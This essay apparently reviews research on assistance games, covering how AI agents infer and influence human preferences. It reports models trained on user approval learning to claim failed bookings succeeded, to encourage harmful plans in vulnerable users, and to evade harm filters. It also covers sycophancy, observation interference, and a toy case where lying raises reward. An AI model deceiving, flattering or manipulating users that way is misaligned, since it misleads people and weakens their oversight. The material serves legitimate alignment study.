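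An agent can also affect an answer by changing what the human knows when she gives it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this in games where the human and the agent share a reward but each sees only part of the world. It defines an action as interfering with the human's observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her more information about the world.

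An agent that shares the human's reward often does best by being open. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an agent tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs run on graphics chips, and succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without any report she shouldn't run it, because the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. If the agent first switches on logging, she sees whether the installation worked and runs the experiment only when it did, which raises the expected reward to 0.5. The best agent therefore reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, where earlier work had shown that an agent can earn better feedback by hiding error messages.

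They also prove that an agent with no private information never needs to interfere if both parties play optimally. In other cases, interfering can help the human for one of three reasons.

In the simplest case, the agent knows something it can't tell the human. For example, she asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA so that she can install one. The agent knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't send her a message, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. She then chooses a version that works. If she knows that the agent does this, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. The agent wouldn't need to hide any versions if it could tell her which ones work, although messages take time to read and she may misunderstand them.

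In another example, the agent interferes to find out what the human wants. She is choosing between two machines for a computing job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The agent makes one of them look like a graphics machine, watches which one she picks, and uses what it learns to schedule later jobs for her. Emmons and colleagues show that the agent does not need to do this if she can tell it her preferences directly, but they had in mind an agent with so many decisions to make that asking her about each would be tiresome.

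The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings for a command is better, by either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual would tell the human exactly how much better it is, while a short summary would tell her only which one is better, so that she expects a gain of 4. If she chooses according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she picks the better setting as follows:

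| What she reads | Chance of picking the better setting | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 73% if the gain is 1, 99.9% if it is 7 | 3.86 |

The summary gives her slightly more because it makes the small gain look worth caring about. Emmons and colleagues interpret this to mean that a long document is easier to misread.

They then simulated a human choosing among five products, with an agent that could hide some of them. When she chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did. When she chose more rationally, hiding too many products wasted her knowledge. If the agent had no private information, each additional product it hid reduced the reward. An agent that underestimates how well people choose could therefore take decisions away from them while trying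 to help.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities, although she will be less certain. But few users know an assistant's policy, and someone who doesn't know that the agent disguises machines will believe that a graphics machine was available.

### Do assistance games remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues claim that they do, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward and not on human feedback. The three agents show that this is right in one important respect, since an agent that pursues the true reward and understands how its wording affects people gains nothing from a false answer about what they want.

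The shared reward also gives the human a reason to be honest. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that, if she can report her preference between each pair of options, reporting honestly is always her best move. The proof doesn't yet cover a human whose judgement is noisy and who interacts with the agent repeatedly.

The claim is too strong if applied to deception in general. Suppose the human again has β = 1, but the better setting is better by only 1. If the agent tells her so, she picks it 73% of the time. If it tells her that the gain is 7 and she believes it, she picks it 99.9% of the time. Her true expected reward rises from 0.73 to 0.999, so an agent that cares only about this reward should lie. It would have no reason to lie if her dislike of being lied to outweighed the 0.27 she gains, or if she knew about the exaggeration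 and allowed for it. The shared reward ensures that the agent deceives her only when it expects her to benefit, which will be often if it thinks her judgement is poor.

An agent can also mislead itself about what the human wants. *CIRL Wireheading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example with two situations. In the first, the agent perceives the human's actions correctly, but they don't reveal which situation she prefers. In the second, the agent's sensors are faulty, so when she tries to leave, it sees her choosing to stay. The post concludes that the agent will infer that she likes the second situation and will keep returning there. The agent isn't rewarded for misleading evidence, but it doesn't know that the evidence is misleading. The author acknowledges in the comments that propaganda or drugs that make the human act against her own preferences would have much the same effect.

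The claim also depends on how developers compute the reward during training. In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, the score depends only on the blueprint, so the assistant can't raise its score by changing what the person says. In their proposal for chatbots, a language model would judge the assistant. If the judge relied on the simulated user's final remarks, the assistant could gain by talking her into being satisfied. A judge that compared the result with her original task would be harder to influence.

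*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a robot that has its own objective instead of a reward shared with the human, who has to infer that objective from the robot's behaviour. The robot and the human set a table over two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round, but only one of them can carry at a time. Both gain 1 for every plate on the table, and each receives a penalty for the plates they carry themselves. The penalty is 0.2 times the square of the number of plates for the robot, and 0.25 times the square for the human.

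| | Plates carried by robot | Plates carried by human | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human knows the robot's objective | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Human trusts the robot's behaviour | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot carries only one plate in the first round. A trusting human concludes that carrying plates is hard for it, and carries two in the second round. A more suspicious human, who knew that most robots find plates easy to carry, wouldn't be misled, and the robot would carry all four. If the robot's reward were the same as the human's, it would have no reason to mislead her, because she gets 4 if it does the work and 2 if it tricks her into helping.

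Losey and Sadigh also had ten people balance a simulated pole together with a robot. In some trials, the robot unbalanced the pole at the start to make the person take over. People then controlled the pole for more of the time, but it stayed upright for less. They also wrongly concluded that keeping the pole upright wasn't the robot's goal, yet felt they understood its goal about as well as before. Losey and Sadigh suggest using such behaviour in rehabilitation, where too much help from a robot can hold patients back. A patient might share the goal of rehabilitation and still be misled, as in the example of the exaggerated setting.

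### Models trained on users' approval

Chatbots trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings resemble the answer-scored agent, since their reward depends on how the user responds. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to simulated users, trained it on the conversations those users rated especially high or low, and repeated the process several times.

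In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to carry on as if it hadn't yet tried. Sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. This is a leading question in the sense used here, because a user who no longer wants the ticket has no reason to complain about not getting it.

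In other settings, the model learned to encourage people tempted by drugs or violence, and to agree with political views, however extreme. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, including a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Most real users would not reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a set of users of whom only 2% would. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. The ability to adapt to each user, which helps an assistant learn preferences, also let the model find the people whose approval was easiest to win.

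The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training mix, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

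Williams and colleagues also read the model's reasoning in conversations with vulnerable users. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions. If it does, a model trained purely on approval can produce the same justification as an assistant that deceives someone for that person's own good, so a developer can't reliably tell the two apart by their stated motives.

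The main limitation is that the researchers simulated the users and instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. They concede that one setting, in which users enjoyed the results of harmful choices, was unrealistic. They point to a concurrent study with human evaluators, in which RLHF also taught models to mislead people. The simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training on longer ones was too unstable for the researchers to learn much from it.

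Later work suggests that training on approval is not the only thing that makes models flatter their users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at each stage of training in three families of open models, using three tests for a total of nine comparisons. Models that had learned to imitate example replies, but had not yet been trained on preferences, already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the model OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 80% to 82% with preference training, and then to 94% after a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

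*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated two kinds of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models. Models trained only to predict text already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more weight if the suggestion came from a professor, but they mostly kept their own answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than the original model. When the user named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones.

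The two studies seem to disagree about the untrained models, which changed many correct answers under pressure in Yang and colleagues' tests. However, Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, the strongest of which included citations, and judged free-form replies, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and multiple-choice questions.

Neither study contradicts Williams and colleagues, who compared the same model before and after training on approval and found new kinds of manipulation. A model can also learn to please people by imitating text, without being rewarded for it. An assistance game changes what the agent is rewarded for, but an agent built on a language model may start with a habit of agreeing with users. It will lose that habit only if the training tasks include cases where agreement leads to the wrong result.

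## What if the human does not yet know what they want?

Assistance games assume that the human knows θ from the start. Leike and colleagues objected that such a human could simply state her reward function. They added that people usually aren't aware of all their preferences, which is part of what makes the problem hard.

Whether the human knows θ affects how the agent should interpret her answers. Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent for the lightest hiking boots under £100. The agent asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. If she knows θ, the agent can rely on that answer. But she may be new to hiking and never have thought about wet rock. Her "yes" then reflects only what she has considered, and the agent would learn more by describing a wet descent than by repeating the question.

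What a question can achieve depends on why she doesn't know.

| Situation | Example | What her answer tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| θ is fixed, but she is still learning it | Whether she will like a new soup | Her current estimate, which may be wrong |
| Her preference forms during the conversation | How deep a tread she wants on her boots | Nothing, or something she has made up on the spot |
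| The agent's own actions change her preference | Whether she wants an expensive brand that the agent has praised | A preference that the agent may have produced |

### Learning by trying

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a human who finds out what she likes only by trying it. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown. The name comes from slot machines, and each option is an "arm". In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

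1. The human suggests an option, based on the rewards she has received so far.
2. The agent sees her suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees what the agent picked and receives the reward. The agent doesn't see the reward.

Here θ describes how rewarding each option is, and neither party knows it. The benchmark for regret is now always picking the best option.

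If the human knows θ and only slips occasionally, the agent can pick whatever she has suggested most often, and its expected regret will stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. This rule can fail badly if she is still learning θ.

Suppose the agent makes the human's lunch every day. A sandwich is always worth 0.5 to her. A new soup is worth 1 on 80% of days and nothing on the others, so it averages 0.8. She starts with the soup, then asks for whichever has had the better average so far. If the first bowl is bad, which has a 20% chance of happening, her average for soup is 0 and she asks for a sandwich the next day. An agent that follows her most frequent request, or the latest one if there is a tie, makes her a sandwich. She never has a reason to ask for soup again, and the pair loses an average of 0.3 per lunch from then on. The agent takes each new request as further evidence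 that she prefers sandwiches, although all of these requests result from one bad bowl.

Chan and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can occur, and that an agent can prevent it if the human suggests the option with the best average to date more often than any other. The agent has to keep trying every option for her, but less and less often. In the lunch example, it would sometimes serve soup when she had asked for a sandwich. Her average for soup would then approach 0.8, and she would start asking for it.

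### Why a better learner can be harder to help

A human who learns poorly by herself can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose every reward is either 1 or 0, and the human follows a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift". She suggests the same option again after a 1 and a random other option after a 0. This is a poor strategy for someone acting alone, because she abandons even the best option after a single 0. But the agent can infer from each suggestion exactly what reward she has just received. It can then use the best strategy available to a player who sees the rewards, and Chan and colleagues proved that the pair does as well as that player would.

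A more careful learner takes her whole history into account, so she may stay with an option after a bad result and the agent won't know that it was bad. If the agent is to pick the wrong one of N options with probability at most f, her suggestions must carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 16 options and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits.

The researchers tested this with four options, 50 rounds and simulated humans who learned in different ways. They trained a neural network to act as the agent. The table shows how much the agent's help changed the total reward.

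| How the human learns | Agent has the right model of her | Agent assumes she already knows θ |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks each option as often as she thinks it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Uses a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

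With help, the win-stay, lose-shift human had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best learner achieved alone. The best learner had little room to improve and did slightly worse with help, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the agent's imperfect training. A perfectly trained agent could always avoid making her results worse by copying her suggestions.

The right-hand column shows the results when the agent assumes that a learner already knows what she wants. In four of the five cases, the agent's help was worse than no help. In a separate test, the researchers gave an agent with this assumption five of the human's choices. For three of the five kinds of learner, the agent's resulting belief about θ was less accurate than its prior.

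In the basic version of the game, the human can't say how much she liked something. If she could, the agent could ask "How was the soup?" instead of "What would you like tomorrow?" An honest answer would reveal the reward, the same information that makes the win-stay, lose-shift human so easy to help. She could also use a better strategy for her own choices.

Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, later reviewed it in *summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper*. Chan considers its main result to be that an agent may prevent the human from finding out what she likes if it ignores that she is still learning. But the setting may be too simple to be interesting, and the paper has no data from real people. Chan finds it far from obvious how to build the idea into practical algorithms.

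### Preferences that form in conversation

A new hiker shopping for boots can't try every pair and may not know which features to compare. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that assistants rely too heavily on clarifying questions because their designers assume that users already have complete preferences. The paper's model, CoPref, uses a classification of product features from economics.

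| Kind of feature | What the user needs in order to form a preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price or size |
| Experience | Examples to react to | Whether a film should build tension slowly |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

The user starts with preferences about only a few features. She forms a preference about another feature when the agent mentions it in a way that suits that type of feature. A question, an explanation or an example works for a search feature, but a question about an experience or credence feature has no effect.

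The researchers tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% used both kinds of help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

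Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real person's history, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper chooses among them using only the preferences she has formed by then, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target.

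Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time when the shopper had to form her preferences in conversation. Part of this drop comes from having to find out the preferences in five turns. Results for GPT-5.2 help separate this effect from the effect of preferences that the shopper has not yet formed. It succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions were enough to bring out every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

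None of the five models tested explained technical features, although their instructions included a summary of the theory. They showed examples, but often described them only in terms the shopper had already used. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm things they had already made clear. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that asking more questions wouldn't be enough.

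Informing shoppers also made them better judges of the recommendations. With complete preferences and complete descriptions, shoppers picked the target more often than the assistants ranked it first.

However, CoShop leaves out an important part of preference construction, which is that the way an agent explains a feature can change what a person comes to prefer. The target item fixes what the shopper will prefer once she understands a feature, so θ exists all along and only her awareness of it grows. A slanted explanation of lyocell leads her to the same preference as a fair one. Saracay and colleagues also assume that a preference never changes once she has formed it. Their study with real people counted any stated preference as a success, so it can't show whether different examples would have led the same person to want a different sweater.

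### Which version of the person should the agent serve?

If the agent can change what someone wants, its designer has to decide which of that person's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

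In their model, θ can change at every step, and the agent's actions affect how it changes. Under their definition, an agent influences someone's preferences if those preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing.

Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, who at first hates the idea of being shown conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that is worth 100. Showing him three in a row earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 0. A system that adds up how much Bob likes each item when he sees it will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

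We can use the hiking boots to compare objectives. If the agent keeps quiet, the woman buys the light pair. If it talks to her about the boots, she comes to want a more expensive pair and buys that. We subtract 1 for the time and trouble the conversation takes her.

| Plan | Value by her preferences before the talk | Value by her preferences after the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet, and she buys the light pair | 5 | 3 |
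| Talk, and she buys the expensive pair | 2 − 1 = 1 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column below applies each to the boots, and the last gives a weakness they identify.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Does the agent talk? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Yes | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Yes | Ignores all her earlier objections |
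| Initial reward | Hers at the start | No | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the agent | No | Can't help her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they develop | No | May leave the agent little to do |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | No | Can favour clickbait |
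| Privileged reward | A set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | Somebody has to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those she might have, each of which must find the plan at least as good as inaction | No | Inaction may be the only plan that qualifies |

The objective can still lead to influence in other cases, despite the "no" in this example. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one.

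Initial preferences can also outlast the person's reasons for them. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer, and will try to persuade him again if he changes his mind. Assistants that remember their users could cause a milder form of this problem. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested answers to 20 questions that involved a choice between values. When the assistant's memory held only neutral information, at most 3% of answers told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. This share was higher when the memory included a note that the user liked brevity, and highest when it held a planted preference. The user couldn't see that a stored note had shaped the advice.

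Changing how far ahead the agent plans isn't a reliable solution either. An agent that looks further ahead has more ways to influence people and more time to benefit from that influence. One that looks only a step ahead has no reason to avoid clickbait, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the safest of the eight because it leaves no version of the person worse off than if the agent had done nothing. But it also gives every version a veto, so a beginner who doesn't yet care about grip can block the advice that would make her care. The researchers conclude that designers must either accept an agent that is often too cautious to help or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

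### Teaching or steering

The boots example doesn't include what the agent said. It might have explained that the light pair has a shallow tread, which slips on wet rock. Or it might have said that serious hikers would laugh at the light pair. Most people would say the agent was teaching in the first case and steering in the second, but the numbers are the same, so all eight objectives give the same result for both. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make the influence look welcome.

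So the difference must be in how the agent changes her preference. We can test the proposed criteria with a third reply, in which the agent truthfully praises the expensive pair's grip but doesn't mention that the pair is heavy and takes weeks to break in.

| Test | Explains the grip | Appeals to status | Leaves out drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves of the result afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes, until her feet hurt |
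| Her earlier and later preferences both favour it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The agent influences her openly | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| She has given permission for this kind of influence | Probably passes | Probably fails | Fails |
| The effect depends on her own needs | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Her later approval can't distinguish the three replies, because each one produces the preference she then judges it by. Requiring both her earlier and later preferences to agree rules out all three, including the useful explanation.

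Researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden from its target. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) holds that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. The appeal to status supports this view, because the woman can see what the agent is doing and may still feel embarrassed about the light boots.

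The same paper proposes permission as the test. People have preferences about how their preferences change, and they generally welcome changes they start themselves by gathering knowledge or experience. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) similarly accepts learning and rejects manipulation and induced addiction. By asking for help with boots, the woman has arguably agreed to hear about grip, but not to be shamed into spending more. Someone who asked a fitness coach to push her might have agreed to some shaming.

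She can't give the agent specific permission to tell her about treads before she knows that they matter, so the agent has to guess what her general request covers. Her preferences about being influenced may also be unsettled, and the agent could influence those too. *Recognising the importance of preference change* adds that a weak preference about one's own preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

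The last test in the table adapts the idea of a leading question, which pushes people towards one answer regardless of what they want. The woman has no preference about treads yet, but she has other aims, such as not falling. If she walks only on dry paths, the explanation gives her no reason to change her mind, but the appeal to status pushes her just as hard.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of choice that makes this test more precise. In the model, people first evaluate the options by separate values, such as safety and cost, then weigh these values against each other where they can, and finally decide. The explanation of grip improves her evaluation of safety but leaves her to decide how much safety is worth. The reply that leaves out drawbacks also informs her about safety, so it passes the test, but it distorts the overall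 comparison by hiding that the expensive pair is heavier and less comfortable. To catch this, the agent would have to check whether she would keep her new preference after hearing the drawbacks, most simply by telling her about them.

Existing evaluations differ on what kinds of influence are acceptable. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) takes off three points if an assistant uses subtle tactics, such as unsolicited counterarguments, to steer users away from a value they have stated. Under a separate heading, it takes off seven points if the assistant says nothing about a factual error. The assistant may therefore lose points for an unprompted remark about grip if the woman says she values travelling light, but it will lose points for staying silent if she says that light boots grip as well as heavy ones. Her original request for the lightest pair could rest on either the value or the mistaken belief,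 so the assistant may have to ask which.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) instead looks for replies that change people's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect their authentic values. One example is a confident moral verdict that the user adopts without thinking it through. This standard is harder to apply to someone who is still forming their values, because it works best when there are settled values to compare with.

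In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted it to leave the decision to them, and many wanted it to be impartial. An agent can meet both wishes and still mention wet rock, as long as it also mentions the weight and lets the woman choose.

### When no single θ exists

Some people may be unable to rank their options even with all the facts and plenty of time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good. They call this a preferential gap and cite experiments showing that real people have such gaps.

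A preferential gap differs from a tie. If she valued the two countries exactly equally, a slightly higher salary in one would lead her to choose it. With a preferential gap, the extra money may make no difference, because she still can't compare freedom with security.

The usual model of the human can't represent someone who doesn't yet know what she wants. Each value of θ assigns a number to every option, so she must either prefer one of any two options or value them equally. The agent's uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because it is only about which ranking she has, and she doesn't have one yet.

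Suppose the agent makes her choose, and over several days she picks each country half the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the agent concludes that the two countries are equally good. It then asks again with a higher salary abroad. With β = 1, the model predicts that she would choose to move 73% of the time if she valued the increase at 1. She still splits her answers evenly, so the agent concludes that extra money is worth nothing to her. It may carry this mistake into decisions where she cares about money a great deal.

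*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a human who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the agent, because she may reverse her choice when it asks again. In the off-switch game, an agent has less reason to defer to someone whose decisions seem unreliable. Forcing her to answer could therefore make the agent less willing to let her stop it. The paper notes that developers who collect preference data for language models usually don't let people say they can't compare two replies.

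The obvious remedy is to allow that answer and use a model that can represent it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option several scores, one for each value, or a range of scores. The agent could then recognise a hard choice and point it out instead of treating it as a tie. But such a model won't always determine what the agent should do, and if something has to be done, the human must still decide.

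They accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other. Buying boots is probably one of these tasks. A general assistant is harder to design. If it adds up rewards across all its tasks, it has a reason to persuade users to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy.

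To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant incomplete preferences. It would rank the ways of doing its current task but have no preference about which task the user gives it. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. For general-purpose assistants, they would replace the goal of matching one person's preferences with standards for a good assistant that the people affected would have to agree on.

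## What does being asked do to people?

Much of the evidence on influence so far comes from mathematical models and simulated users, but several experiments have measured how a machine's questions affect real people. A question can change what someone believes about the agent, what she pays attention to, and what she says she wants. These effects need separate measurements, because a question can make someone check the agent's next actions less carefully without changing what she wants.

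### Less checking after an answer

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an AI assistant in three everyday decision scenarios, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half received a reply straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

Each scenario had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one part, for example, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week and can either fit it herself or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preference in two of the three parts. The researchers prepared the paragraphs of the replies in advance and planted a fault in two of the three replies each person saw. A faulty paragraph followed the user's preference but broke the requirement, for instance by recommending a lock she could fit herself but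 that would take two weeks to arrive. In the group that answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other in the part it hadn't. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find every fault by comparing the reply with the list.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
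| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faults that people named when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that people checked less and accepted more after answering questions, but not how many more faults they missed. They also spent less time on correct replies, so finding fewer faults doesn't fully explain the shorter reviews.

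People who had answered questions accepted more faulty replies, mostly when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those replies, compared with 43% when the fault was in the part it had not asked about, which is close to the 39% in the group that answered no questions. People who had answered questions also named significantly fewer of the faults in the parts they had been asked about (23% against 37%).

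People who answered questions felt that the assistant better understood what mattered to them, and they felt less need to double-check its plans. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly from the other group's.

The assistant did not intend to mislead anyone. Its questions gave a benefit and a drawback for each option, and its replies followed the answers faithfully. Removing an agent's incentives to influence people would therefore not remove this effect. Zheng and colleagues suggest that asking and answering a question makes the matter feel settled. In the lock example, the user is right that the assistant has understood her wish to fit the lock herself, but she cannot infer anything about the delivery date from that.

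Part of the extra acceptance is welcome, since requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of replies to 11%, presumably because the replies suited people better. The study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of receiving a personalised reply. Researchers could separate them by adding a group whose preferences the assistant already knows and uses without asking.

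These results suggest that asking a question can reduce the human's attention, which methods for calculating a question's value usually treat as fixed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 replies contain a fault. At the rates in the table, people accept 7.8 of the faulty replies if the assistant asks nothing and 10.4 if it asks two questions. The questions would have to prevent a quarter of the faults, 5 of the 20, to bring the number that people accept back to 7.8. This calculation leaves out the benefit of replies that fit better, which may well be larger.

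The participants didn't have to live in the apartments they chose, and people might check more carefully when they do. On the other hand, the planted faults were relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources.

### Questions that show what the agent has learned

People also draw conclusions about an agent from its choice of question. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that puts away dishes. The arm already knows where to stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. To find out, it shows the user two movements and asks which she prefers.

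An efficient question contrasts a low movement that stacks the dishes correctly with a high one that doesn't stack them at all. The robot learns a lot about height from the answer, but the user sees it put dishes in the wrong place and concludes that it still doesn't know where they go. The robot could instead show two movements that both stack the dishes correctly and vary in height along the way. The user would then see what the robot knows and what it doesn't, but if both movements have the same average height, the robot would learn nothing from her answer.

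The researchers' method looks for a question that does both jobs, by maximising

information gain about θ + λ × (the human's belief in what the robot has actually learned)

The second term is the probability the human would assign to the robot's true state of knowledge after seeing the question, and λ sets its weight. To estimate this term, the robot assumes that people see it as unsure about whatever varies between the options and sure about whatever stays the same. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions increasingly serve to show what it knows.

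In an online survey, Habibian and colleagues showed 50 people questions designed only to reveal what the robot knew. Participants correctly identified which preferences the robot was unsure about. The researchers then ran two studies with a real robot arm, each with ten people, and compared the combined method with one that maximised information gain alone.

In the first study, people answered eight questions for each task and then watched what the robot had learned to do. They rated the final behaviour about equally for both methods, but found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing.

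The second study tested whether people's beliefs about the robot were accurate. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With the combined method, people recognised that it hadn't learned this but had learned the rest. With information gain alone, they were unsure about everything, including what it had learned. In a stacking task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six with the combined method, but answered all twelve with information gain alone because they never felt confident in the robot.

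Each study had only ten people and a few preferences to learn, so these results show that the benefit is possible, but not how large it would be elsewhere. The influence also helps only to the extent that the display is accurate. If the robot is confident but wrong about where the dishes go, both options will show the same mistake. An attentive user could spot it but couldn't report it in these experiments, because she could only choose the option she preferred or answer "I don't know".

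### Telling people where to look

An agent can also say directly what it is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee. People can't attend to everything while demonstrating a task, so they may keep the mug level but forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot identifies which features the demonstrations left unclear, discards what it had inferred about them, and asks the user to compare pairs of movements. It can also tell the user that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and ask them to focus on that.

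Twelve people tried the method with and without the corrected starting belief, and with and without the explanation. The researchers told them the goal was to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. After ten questions, the corrected belief and the explanation each significantly improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced people's workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

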